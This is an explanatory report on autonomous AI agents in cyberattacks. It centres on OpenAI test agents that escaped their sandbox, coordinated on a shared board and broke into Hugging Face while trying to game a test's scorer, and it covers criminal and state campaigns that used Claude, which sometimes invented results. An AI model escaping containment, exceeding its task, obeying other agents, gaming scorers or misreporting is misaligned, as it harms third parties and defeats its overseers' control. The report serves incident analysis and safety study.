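# What autonomous AI agents can do in attacks on software platforms

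## What is an autonomous AI agent, and what counts as an attack by one?

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in many steps, with a trained AI model choosing each step based on the result of the last one. Companies sell such agents mainly for writing software and doing office work. Agents can also break into computers, and since 2025 they have carried out large parts of real intrusions with little human direction. According to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, a group with likely ties to China used agents against about thirty organisations in September 2025. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public.

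The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that computer scientists have used it in different ways since the 1970s and that the leading AI companies still define it differently. OpenAI's definition emphasizes the result: "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, emphasizes control, describing systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic's definition is more useful for studying intrusions, because the main question about a break-in is who or what chose each step.

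### Model, harness and agent

The model is the trained AI system, apart from any software around it. A language model takes in text and produces text, and by itself can do nothing else to a computer. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks, and may coordinate many agents at once. Several authors call this a "scaffold" or "scaffolding". An agent is a model running in a loop inside a harness, where it repeatedly chooses an action, uses a tool and receives the result.

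Suppose a shopkeeper's invoicing program gets the total wrong whenever a customer has a discount, and she asks an agent to find and fix the bug. The harness sends the model her request and a list of tools for reading files, changing files, and running the program's tests. Although the shopkeeper did not say which file to open, the model replies with a request to read the one that computes totals, and the harness sends back its contents. The model's next reply contains a guess that the program subtracts the discount twice, and a request to run the tests. One test fails in the way the guess predicts. The model writes a corrected line, and the harness saves it and reruns the tests, which all pass. The model's last reply only describes the fix and requests no tool, so the harness ends the run.

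*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides this loop into eight stages, including planning, choosing an action, carrying it out, observing the result and reflecting on it. Simple agents skip some of these stages, while others repeat the cycle of action and observation many times under a single plan. In the simplest version, the loop ends only when the model replies without requesting another tool. Harnesses therefore add limits on turns, money or time, according to Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*.

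The same loop that repairs invoices can look for a way into a network if it is given other tools and a different request. There are legitimate reasons to build such a system. A security-research harness is one built to find or test weaknesses in software, usually for defence or evaluation. Safeguards are the measures developers use to try to keep criminals from using their models, such as refusal training, filters and account bans.

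Attackers had automated tools long before they had agents. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) borrows the distinction between automation and autonomy from robotics. An automated system follows steps that someone set in advance, as a welding robot does, whereas an autonomous one adapts to situations its designers never programmed. A traditional vulnerability scanner crawls a website and flags whatever matches a known pattern. An agent can pick out a promising part of the site, write a program to test it, and interpret the results.

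### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists usually describe an intrusion as a sequence of stages, or "kill chain":

- **Choosing a target.** The attacker settles on an organisation, or on whichever organisations turn out to have a particular weakness.
- **Surveying it.** The attacker lists the machines, services and accounts visible from outside and looks for weak points.
- **Getting in.** This takes either a flaw in some software or a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. A flaw unknown to the software's maker when an attacker first uses it is a zero-day. Plenty of intrusions need no flaw at all, because somebody left a working password in a public file.
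- **Gaining privileges.** The first foothold tends to carry few rights, so the attacker looks for a way to act as an administrator.
- **Lateral movement.** The attacker goes from one compromised system to others inside the same organisation, often with credentials found along the way.
- **Taking data.** The attacker copies out whatever was worth the trouble.

Real attacks are less orderly than the list. Attackers have to survey each new machine they reach, and many also arrange a way back in, which Shahriar and colleagues count as a separate stage. MITRE's catalogue of techniques, ATT&CK, is divided more finely, into 14 "tactics".

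The stage of an attack at which AI is used makes a large difference. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 69% had used the company's models to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% had used them for lateral movement. An attacker can write malware without time pressure, but lateral movement requires reacting to an unfamiliar network while its owners may be watching. The study included only accounts that Anthropic had enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general.

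A platform here means an online service that hosts other people's software, data or accounts. Keeping attackers out is particularly hard for such a service because, unlike a bank, it has to accept files from strangers as part of its business. When a user uploads a dataset, the platform's own machines open it to prepare a preview, and some datasets come with code that must run before anyone can read the data. A stranger can thus get the platform's internal machines to process files he made. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI platforms are "uniquely exposed" in this data-processing pipeline, where the July intruders first ran code on its servers. "Uniquely" is probably too strong, since services that build and test customers' software also routinely run strangers' code.

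Platforms are also worth more to an attacker than most single victims, because they hold the data and credentials of many organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who breached one online software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

### Four degrees of autonomy

AI systems did more of this in some cases than in others, and people did the rest. A four-step scale covers the range.

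| Step | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Answers questions, suggests methods, drafts code or messages | Carry out every action |
| Single tasks | Carries out a bounded job, such as scanning a network or sorting stolen files | Decide on each job and join the results together |
| Supervised operation | Runs most stages and chooses the actions within them | Set the target and approve key steps |
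| Undirected operation | Runs all stages, including the choice of target | Start the agent on some task, but give the intrusion no direction |

*A double-edged bleeding edge*, by the security firm Sophos, describes a similar gradient by comparing it to driving a car. At the low end, a human drives with the AI in the passenger seat, and at the high end, the AI drives while the human sets the destination. One ransomware group in the Sophos survey used chatbots to help develop its tools, which is the adviser's role. The LameHug malware queried an online model for commands while it ran on the victim's computer, so the model performed a single task inside an operation that people had designed. The September 2025 campaign, which Anthropic labels GTG-1002, was supervised. The agents did most of the work, but according to MITRE, a person reviewed and approved a summary of the collected data before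 any of it was exfiltrated. The July 2026 intrusion was undirected.

In public reports, "autonomous" can mean either supervised or undirected operation, so readers have to check what the people involved did. Guru and colleagues call the AI in GTG-1002 an "autonomous operator", even though humans supervised it. Hugging Face also used "autonomous" to describe an intrusion that no person directed. The distinction is unclear in the research literature too. The top level of Shahriar and colleagues' four-level scale covers systems that work with "minimal or no human intervention", so it includes both an attack with one human approval and an attack with none.

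Mayoral-Vilches would draw the line much more strictly. He argues that if a human can veto an action at any point, that human is part of the system and the system is not fully autonomous. His main example is XBOW, a commercial tool for finding security flaws. Its maker advertised it as needing no human input, but the company's own staff reviewed the findings before submitting them. He has a good case against the advertising, but his top level of autonomy also requires a system to handle every security task under all conditions, which he called aspirational in June 2025. An agent that falls far short of that level can still complete a break-in without human direction.

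For an intrusion that has already happened, it makes more sense to rate the autonomy shown in the event than the autonomy claimed for the product. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) does this for 487 publicly reported cases, labeling each by the highest level of independent action seen in the event. Some cases are still hard to classify. A criminal who names a victim and then leaves the agent alone until the data arrives has approved none of the agent's actions, but has done one stage of the attack himself. Such a case belongs at the upper edge of supervised operation.

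None of the steps measures an agent's skill. Shahriar and colleagues point out that a copilot and a fully autonomous agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a human must approve an action first. A fully autonomous agent may also fail. In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face intrusion, the International AI Safety Report found that AI systems could help with many parts of an attack but "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans, according to TechInformed. This was because agents lost track of where they were and did not recover from simple errors.

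### Misuse, and attacks that nobody ordered

An agent attacks a system when it gains access, or tries to, without permission from someone entitled to give it. This definition excludes authorised security tests and damage that an agent does with access it legitimately has. For example, Kumar and colleagues list a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. This does not count as an attack because the agent did not break in.

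Most known attacks by agents are deliberate misuse, in which a person uses an agent to break into a system, as in GTG-1002. An agent may also break into a system as a way to finish some other task. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the actions in the July intrusion as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for security professionals, agrees that there was no external adversary.

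Kumar and colleagues count 92 failures without an adversary among their 487 publicly disclosed cases, and 87 of the 92 caused real harm. The 92 include destructive commands and unrequested publication of material, so the figure is not a count of intrusions. A collection of public disclosures also cannot show how often such failures happen. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

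The July attack was only partly accidental. The test, ExploitGym, requires models to write working attacks on known software flaws, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents had therefore been told to attack something, but not Hugging Face, which they reached only by circumventing the controls meant to keep them off the internet. If an agent broke into a company while repairing an invoicing program, that would be more surprising and better evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

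Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, and propensity is how often it does something when it is able to. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, which Anthropic's investigators judge by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A case of misuse is mostly relevant to capability and uplift. An attack that nobody ordered is relevant to propensity, but it gives no direct measure of uplift because there was no human attacker to assist.

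### Four kinds of evidence

Public knowledge about these attacks comes from four kinds of source, and each has its own blind spot.

An attacked platform can use the records from its own machines to reconstruct the order of events and publish indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as an address or a file signature, that others can use to check whether the same intruder reached them. The platform has to infer what produced the actions it sees in those records. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July 2026, it did not know which model was behind the attack.

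The model's developer may hold the other half of the evidence: the model's outputs, the instructions it received, and the account or test run it belonged to. Five days after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. But a developer is reporting on its own product, and the SANS commentary advised readers to treat OpenAI's first statement with some suspicion because a story about a dangerously powerful model also advertises the model.

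Outside investigators can check both accounts to the extent that the companies let them see the records. In an update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of the events. It said it was also working with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to assess how the models behaved.

In a controlled test, the experimenters know which model they are running, in which harness and on what task, and they can repeat the test. Some tests, such as ExploitGym, set separate problems, while others use a cyber range, a mock network for testing attackers or defenders. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, including the tools, the computing budget and the removal of refusals, so two teams can get quite different scores from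 the same model.

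## What did OpenAI's agents do to Hugging Face in July 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented intrusion by AI agents, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both published detailed accounts and outside researchers read what the agents wrote as they worked. About 700 of the agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards went on to attack Hugging Face. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

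### Warning signs from May to early July

In May, OpenAI gave some agents in training tasks they could not finish because they had no way to download the files they needed. On 12 May, one of these agents left a note asking whether any other agent had its missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The notes grew into a message board where agents traded requests and findings, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. On 26 May, agents reached the internet, found six publicly exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and used them to create a repository and a small application on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking that episode to the July intrusion.

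OpenAI's staff saw parts of this as it happened. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded an internal server, and engineers investigating the outage found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The engineers rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the people leading that response did not know about the message board or its significance.

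### From the test environment to Hugging Face's servers

The agents escaped the rebuilt test environment by exploiting flaws, including a zero-day, in the software that supported it, and reached the public internet on 8 July. That evening, an agent that had been given an impossible exercise started a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that more than 50 other agents were using the board within a few hours.

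On 9 July an agent searching for ExploitGym solutions found an application hosted on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A Modal customer had set it up to run a related hacking test, CyberGym, and anyone could use it without logging in. The agent took full control of the customer's container, the isolated part of a machine where the application ran. It searched the container for solutions from earlier test runs but found nothing useful. The container also gave the agents freer access to the internet, and they used it as a base for the rest of the campaign. The same day they found a leaked credential for a user's account at another service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", and began storing tools and data there.

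On 10 July, an agent found credentials for Hugging Face in a public dataset on the platform. Fourteen of them worked and allowed uploads, and the agent posted those to the message board. The agents made little progress for the rest of that day. Some tried to open accounts and ran into the platform's checks for bots. Others asked the owners of restricted datasets for access, and only a few got it.

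Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials uploaded a malicious dataset. A Hugging Face server that processed it returned internal files, including credentials for the production systems that serve the platform's users. Another agent repeated the attack and posted the method, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join. At 16:07 UTC, one of them ran its own code on a production server for the first time. By midnight, the agents could control many such servers remotely, and one agent had full control of the underlying machine.

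On 12 July the agents spread from one system to another. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, internal messaging and private network, and used the private network credentials to reach code behind network-level protections. They downloaded the code shortly after midnight on 13 July. Later that day, Hugging Face locked them out and asked Modal to lock them out of the customer's container.

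Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because the agents had not been discussing a time when many of them would run out of budget. Hugging Face's defenders therefore faced a weakened attack on the last day, with most of the attackers already stopped, so the episode is weak evidence of how far the full group would have got.

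### What the agents reached, and where they failed

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, the servers that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained full control of at least one underlying machine and administrator-equivalent access to a connected cluster, a group of machines that work as one system. "Administrator-equivalent" sounds stronger than the access OpenAI describes in detail, which let the agent list what was in the cluster but not change it. In another connected cluster, however, an agent started its own program with control over the host machine, so the agents could alter parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure as well as inspect it.

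The agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, according to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents also read some operational records of searches on the dataset server. They did not affect any other customer-facing models, datasets, packages or Spaces (small applications that users run on the site).

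The intrusion extended beyond those five datasets, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents also got into an internal database and a store of secrets containing 136 keys. According to OpenAI, agents used public Hugging Face datasets to move what they had taken, and a GPT-5.6 agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The agents had encrypted some of this material, but not necessarily all of it.

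Many attempts failed. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a production worker but could not get wider access to the cluster. On 13 July agents changed a private code repository and proposed the change as a draft, but it never reached a release. Many companies build on software that Hugging Face distributes, so a released change could have spread the intrusion to them. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in anything it shipped, no bulk copying of its databases, and no writing to them from the machines it examined. Dubach warns against reading too much into such findings, since a review of logs can only cover what the logs recorded.

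Modal and the software company JFrog had lesser roles. Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", and the damage there was confined to one customer's application. The agents escaped by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's package-storage software. They attacked a copy that OpenAI ran itself, which had no connection to JFrog's cloud service. OpenAI reported the flaws, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted eight in JFrog's release notes credited to OpenAI staff. Other organisations that ran the same software had presumably been exposed to at least some of them.

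OpenAI said on 28 July that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. The agents relayed their traffic through one service, stored data on another, and only read from the other two.

Agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. Agents then took administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

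### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The evidence about the agents' motives comes mainly from their chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do next. This text can show what an agent was trying to achieve at a given step, but does not prove that it had anything like a human motive.

Hugging Face concluded from its reconstruction that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions to avoid solving the exercises. OpenAI wrote much the same on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 transcripts including the chains of thought, concluded instead that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the automated scorer worked, in the hope of deceiving it. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the answers without solving the exercises, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained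 in the wrong way.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found its answer. They could have submitted what they had and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that they did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

The account by Wijk and colleagues is probably closer to the truth for most of the attack, since it draws on the agents' own reasoning and is largely consistent with OpenAI's later summary. Some agents did look for solutions, including the one that searched the application on Modal. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as its summary, still describes the agents as cheating by finding solutions online. In both accounts, the agents were trying to do well on the test. No published evidence suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face or had any use for its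 data outside the exercises.

Impossible exercises contributed to this. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. Agents that found the board also saw others asking for help, which gave them another reason to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly because they expected the results to be useful to everyone on the board, and partly from a general inclination to help their "peers".

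Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and continued anyway, because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Another avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had. A third paused because nobody had asked it to attack a real company. It resumed when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation.

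A few agents refused outright. After reading on the board about the attack, one wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't." But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part.

### How the story came out

Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, three days after locking the agents out. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI, which did not yet know that its agents were responsible, got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

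OpenAI discovered its involvement because of the separate attack on its own network. An alert on 19 July led its investigators to the account at Organization 1, where they found Hugging Face credentials among the stored files. When they warned Hugging Face on 20 July, the company replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack on its own systems. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

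In that announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did receive an internal alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had by then detected, stopped and disclosed the intrusion, so the statement leaves a flattering impression of OpenAI. OpenAI was more candid in its August report, where it conceded that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

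Hugging Face published its full timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. The timeline was 23 pages long, and OpenAI contributed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The two companies' accounts are therefore not fully independent after that date, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation. Hugging Face corrected the timeline on 30 July, Dubach notes. The company clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in OpenAI's test and that an unknown third party had set up the application on Modal. It also stopped describing the five datasets as answer keys.

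OpenAI's technical report and the study by Wijk and colleagues both appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts still differ on small points. In Hugging Face's timeline, for example, the agents ran their first command with full privileges on the outside application at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first confirmed access of that kind to 11:34. The difference does not change the overall account. Both companies pieced the events together from incomplete records.

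OpenAI shut down the research model in late July and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also paused reinforcement learning, a major type of training, on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

The legal consequences are less clear. Schneier, a security expert, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped the lab.

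Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the bill's reporting requirement applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, so the bill might not have required it to be reported.

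### Was it an isolated case?

In late July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity by its models on the same scale, although they had used exposed credentials on a few accounts in other tests. In its technical report a month later, OpenAI called the incident the first known unauthorised attack by a group of agents, but by the end of September it looked much less exceptional.

Early that month, Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. The agents were believed to be OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Volunteers soon found more sites, and Fortune (2026) put the number at 12, including a chemistry wiki that a schoolteacher had set up. Agents edited the chemistry wiki nearly 30 times from May to July to help one another with their tasks. Posting on a wiki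 that anyone can edit is not a break-in. These cases mainly show that the message board inside OpenAI was part of a wider pattern of agents helping one another.

In May 2026, two months before the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI agents under test attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. Moon (2026) reported the attack in *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*.

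On 23 September the non-profit Transluce described attacks on three more services. It attributed two of them to OpenAI's agents, one on a website of Australia's health statistics agency and one on Data USA, a free service that charts American government data. Transluce could not determine whose agents had attacked the third, a digital library at the University of New Mexico. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged activity on "several Australian government websites". Australia's prime minister said that the agents had downloaded unpublished statistics but no patient data.

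The Australian case was far less serious than the one at Hugging Face, but it may be better evidence of how agents behave when nobody has asked them to hack. OpenAI had assigned the agents to answer questions about Australia, not to attack software as in ExploitGym. When public sources did not contain the answers, the agents looked for private sources. After a security service blocked two of their attempts, they moved on to a server that the agency's developers used for testing and got past its bot filters.

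Anthropic has had this problem too. In October 2026 it disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

As far as the public record shows, agents in these other cases did not gain access nearly as deep as the agents did at Hugging Face. But agents from two developers have now gone beyond what their tasks allowed on other people's systems, and several of the cases became known only because outsiders looked for them, so there may be more that no one has found.

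Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission can already fine providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

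## How much of the work do agents do when criminals and states use them?

In the campaigns by criminals and government hackers made public so far, agents did most of the technical work, while people usually picked the victims and decided what to do with the stolen data. These attackers used agents deliberately, whereas nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. Its investigators can read what attackers asked Claude to do, but they cannot see what the same attackers did by hand or with other companies' models. Anthropic gives each group of attackers a label beginning with "GTG", for "generative threat group".

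### The extortion campaign of summer 2025 (GTG-2002)

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

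The agent took part in every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected credentials inside victims' networks, and altered malware so that security software would miss it. It then sorted the stolen records, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Security researchers use the term "vibe hacking" for attacks in which the attacker gives the AI a general goal and leaves it to work out the details.

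Anthropic has described the attacker's role in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In August 2025 it wrote that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how to get into a network and which data to take. OODA Loop's *vibe hacking is now a top ai threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". But in November Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop directing operations".

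Both descriptions could be accurate if the attacker directed each step and Claude decided how to carry it out. The attacker gave Claude a file of preferred methods, but Claude could depart from them. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasize human control in November, since it was presenting a newer campaign as the first of its kind. The attacker probably supervised the extortion campaign and was more closely involved than the people in the cases that followed.

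### Chinese espionage (GTG-1002)

The newer campaign was GTG-1002, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The investigators confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

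Each attack began when a person entered a target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, often working on several organisations at once, and looked for flaws. When it found one, it wrote an attack, tested whether the flaw was exploitable and reported its findings. A person read the report and decided whether to go ahead. The operators got Claude to cooperate by misleading it about the purpose of the work.

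Once inside, Claude collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened. People reviewed the credentials and authorised their use for lateral movement. At one technology company, Claude searched the databases, extracted data and sorted it by its value as intelligence, and a person made the final decision about what to take. Claude also kept detailed notes throughout, so that operators could resume an attack days later. Anthropic found signs that the operators handed their access to other teams once they had what they wanted.

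Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though that figure is disputed. People controlled the main transitions between stages, but a single approval could cover a great deal of activity. In one example that Anthropic published, Claude had already logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted account details and created a backdoor account before a person reviewed the results and approved the removal of data. Claude had made many smaller decisions by then that no one had reviewed.

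It is unclear why so few of the roughly 30 attacks succeeded. Some targets may have had good defences, and Anthropic was banning the attackers' accounts as it found them during its ten-day investigation. Other intrusions may have succeeded without Anthropic being able to confirm them. MITRE has catalogued the techniques used in the campaign, but its entry relies on Anthropic's account and is not independent confirmation.

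### Invented results

Claude's mistakes also held the attackers back. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Invented results are a bigger problem for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent acts on them. If an agent wrongly concludes that it has an administrator's password, it may plan its next ten steps around that password. A simple program can catch this error by trying the password, but checking automatically whether a document is secret or valuable is much harder. An attacker may need a person who knows something about the victim to judge that, and a spy agency that skips the check may pass worthless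 material to its analysts.

Attackers whom Anthropic investigated in 2026 had built more of this checking into their operations. One group of criminals tested stolen credentials in bulk before using or selling them. A Russian-speaking extortionist re-tested agents' findings and kept only those that gave working access, and a French-speaking hacktivist had agents vet findings from several AI models. These checks should reduce the human review that an attack needs. Anthropic has not published error rates for either year, though, so it is hard to say whether the models were reporting their results more accurately or the attackers were better at catching mistakes.

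### Russian espionage (GTG-20006)

Those investigations covered attacks between December 2025 and August 2026. The most elaborate espionage case involved GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

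The group gave most of its routine work to agents. For phishing, which means tricking people into giving up access, agents registered web addresses, set up servers, sent the emails and watched for people who fell for them. Other agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The human operator mostly stepped in to adjust the agents' written instructions.

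People were more involved in the intrusions themselves. A person made each targeting decision, and Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved through their networks under that person's direction. Some scheduled jobs ran with no human involvement, including one that renewed stolen access and one that copied files from victims' cloud storage. These jobs are weak evidence of autonomy because a person had decided in advance what they should do, and an ordinary script can also copy files on a schedule.

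Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine.

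The agents that rewrote malware may matter more in the long run than any of these thefts. When defenders learn to detect a tool, the attacker normally has to spend time and money on a new one. If agents can make the replacement with little of either, detection sets the attacker back much less. Anthropic says only that attackers can now outpace new detections "at least in theory", and it has not shown that this group consistently did so.

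### Data theft and extortion (GTG-50014)

GTG-50014 is a set of criminals who Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. Most of their intrusions began with an exposed credential or one they had stolen. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials that developers had left inside. The operator used a conventional scanning tool, so the search was automated but did not require an agent to make decisions.

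Agents did more once they had a working credential. An operator would give Claude a broad goal, such as using the credential to get into a company or collecting data from a list of victims. Claude examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran programs, summarised the results and kept going until it had finished. According to Anthropic, the operator very often may not have understood the victim's systems and left the specifics to Claude.

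Agents did nearly all of the work in the breach of an online software provider that exposed about 200 of its customers. In another breach of a software provider, Claude had a more limited role. It helped the attacker understand the provider's programming interfaces, create privileged access tokens and build tools for copying data in bulk. Yet this breach exposed data from thousands of customer organisations, many more than the first. Anthropic says that, across its cases, several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step.

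The criminals took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. They claimed they could remotely control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

People pressed the victims to pay and sold whatever they could. After stealing the technology provider's data, they put it on a public website to increase the pressure. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he was extorting.

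Anthropic places this group at the most autonomous end of its range, among operations with minimal human input or supervision. On the four-step scale, it belongs at the upper edge of supervised operation, because the agents could run for hours without help but people had set the goals and were waiting for the data.

### Students, an extortionist and a hacktivist

Three other cases from the same period had different kinds of attackers and a similar division of labour.

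GTG-10007 was a team of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted roughly fifty organisations. Their agents looked for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. One continuous search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In separate work, the operators used their own lab to confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The operators mainly built these systems, read the output and took part in the intrusions. They surveyed government networks in several regions, but Anthropic says they did hands-on work only against victims in China. Another thirteen agents collected material, much of it public military documents, from websites on a schedule without human involvement.

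GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies. The attacker wrote down the scope for each target, and agents then worked without supervision, testing websites and exploiting the flaws they found. After stealing keys for several AI services from one AI vendor, the attacker used similar methods against about thirty AI companies to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways in, and all failed.

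GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Agents surveyed the targets, reviewed code and copied about 140,000 records from a campaign-management service, including people's political opinions. With Claude's help, the hacktivist also found a way to create administrator accounts on websites through a previously undocumented flaw, and the method worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist then combined the stolen records with data from older breaches and built a site where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

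A third of this hacktivist's targets were breached, compared with a handful of about 30 in GTG-1002. A think tank's website is likely to be easier to break into than a major technology company, and Anthropic may have been able to confirm more of the later intrusions, so the higher rate doesn't show that agents had improved.

### The Spanish case

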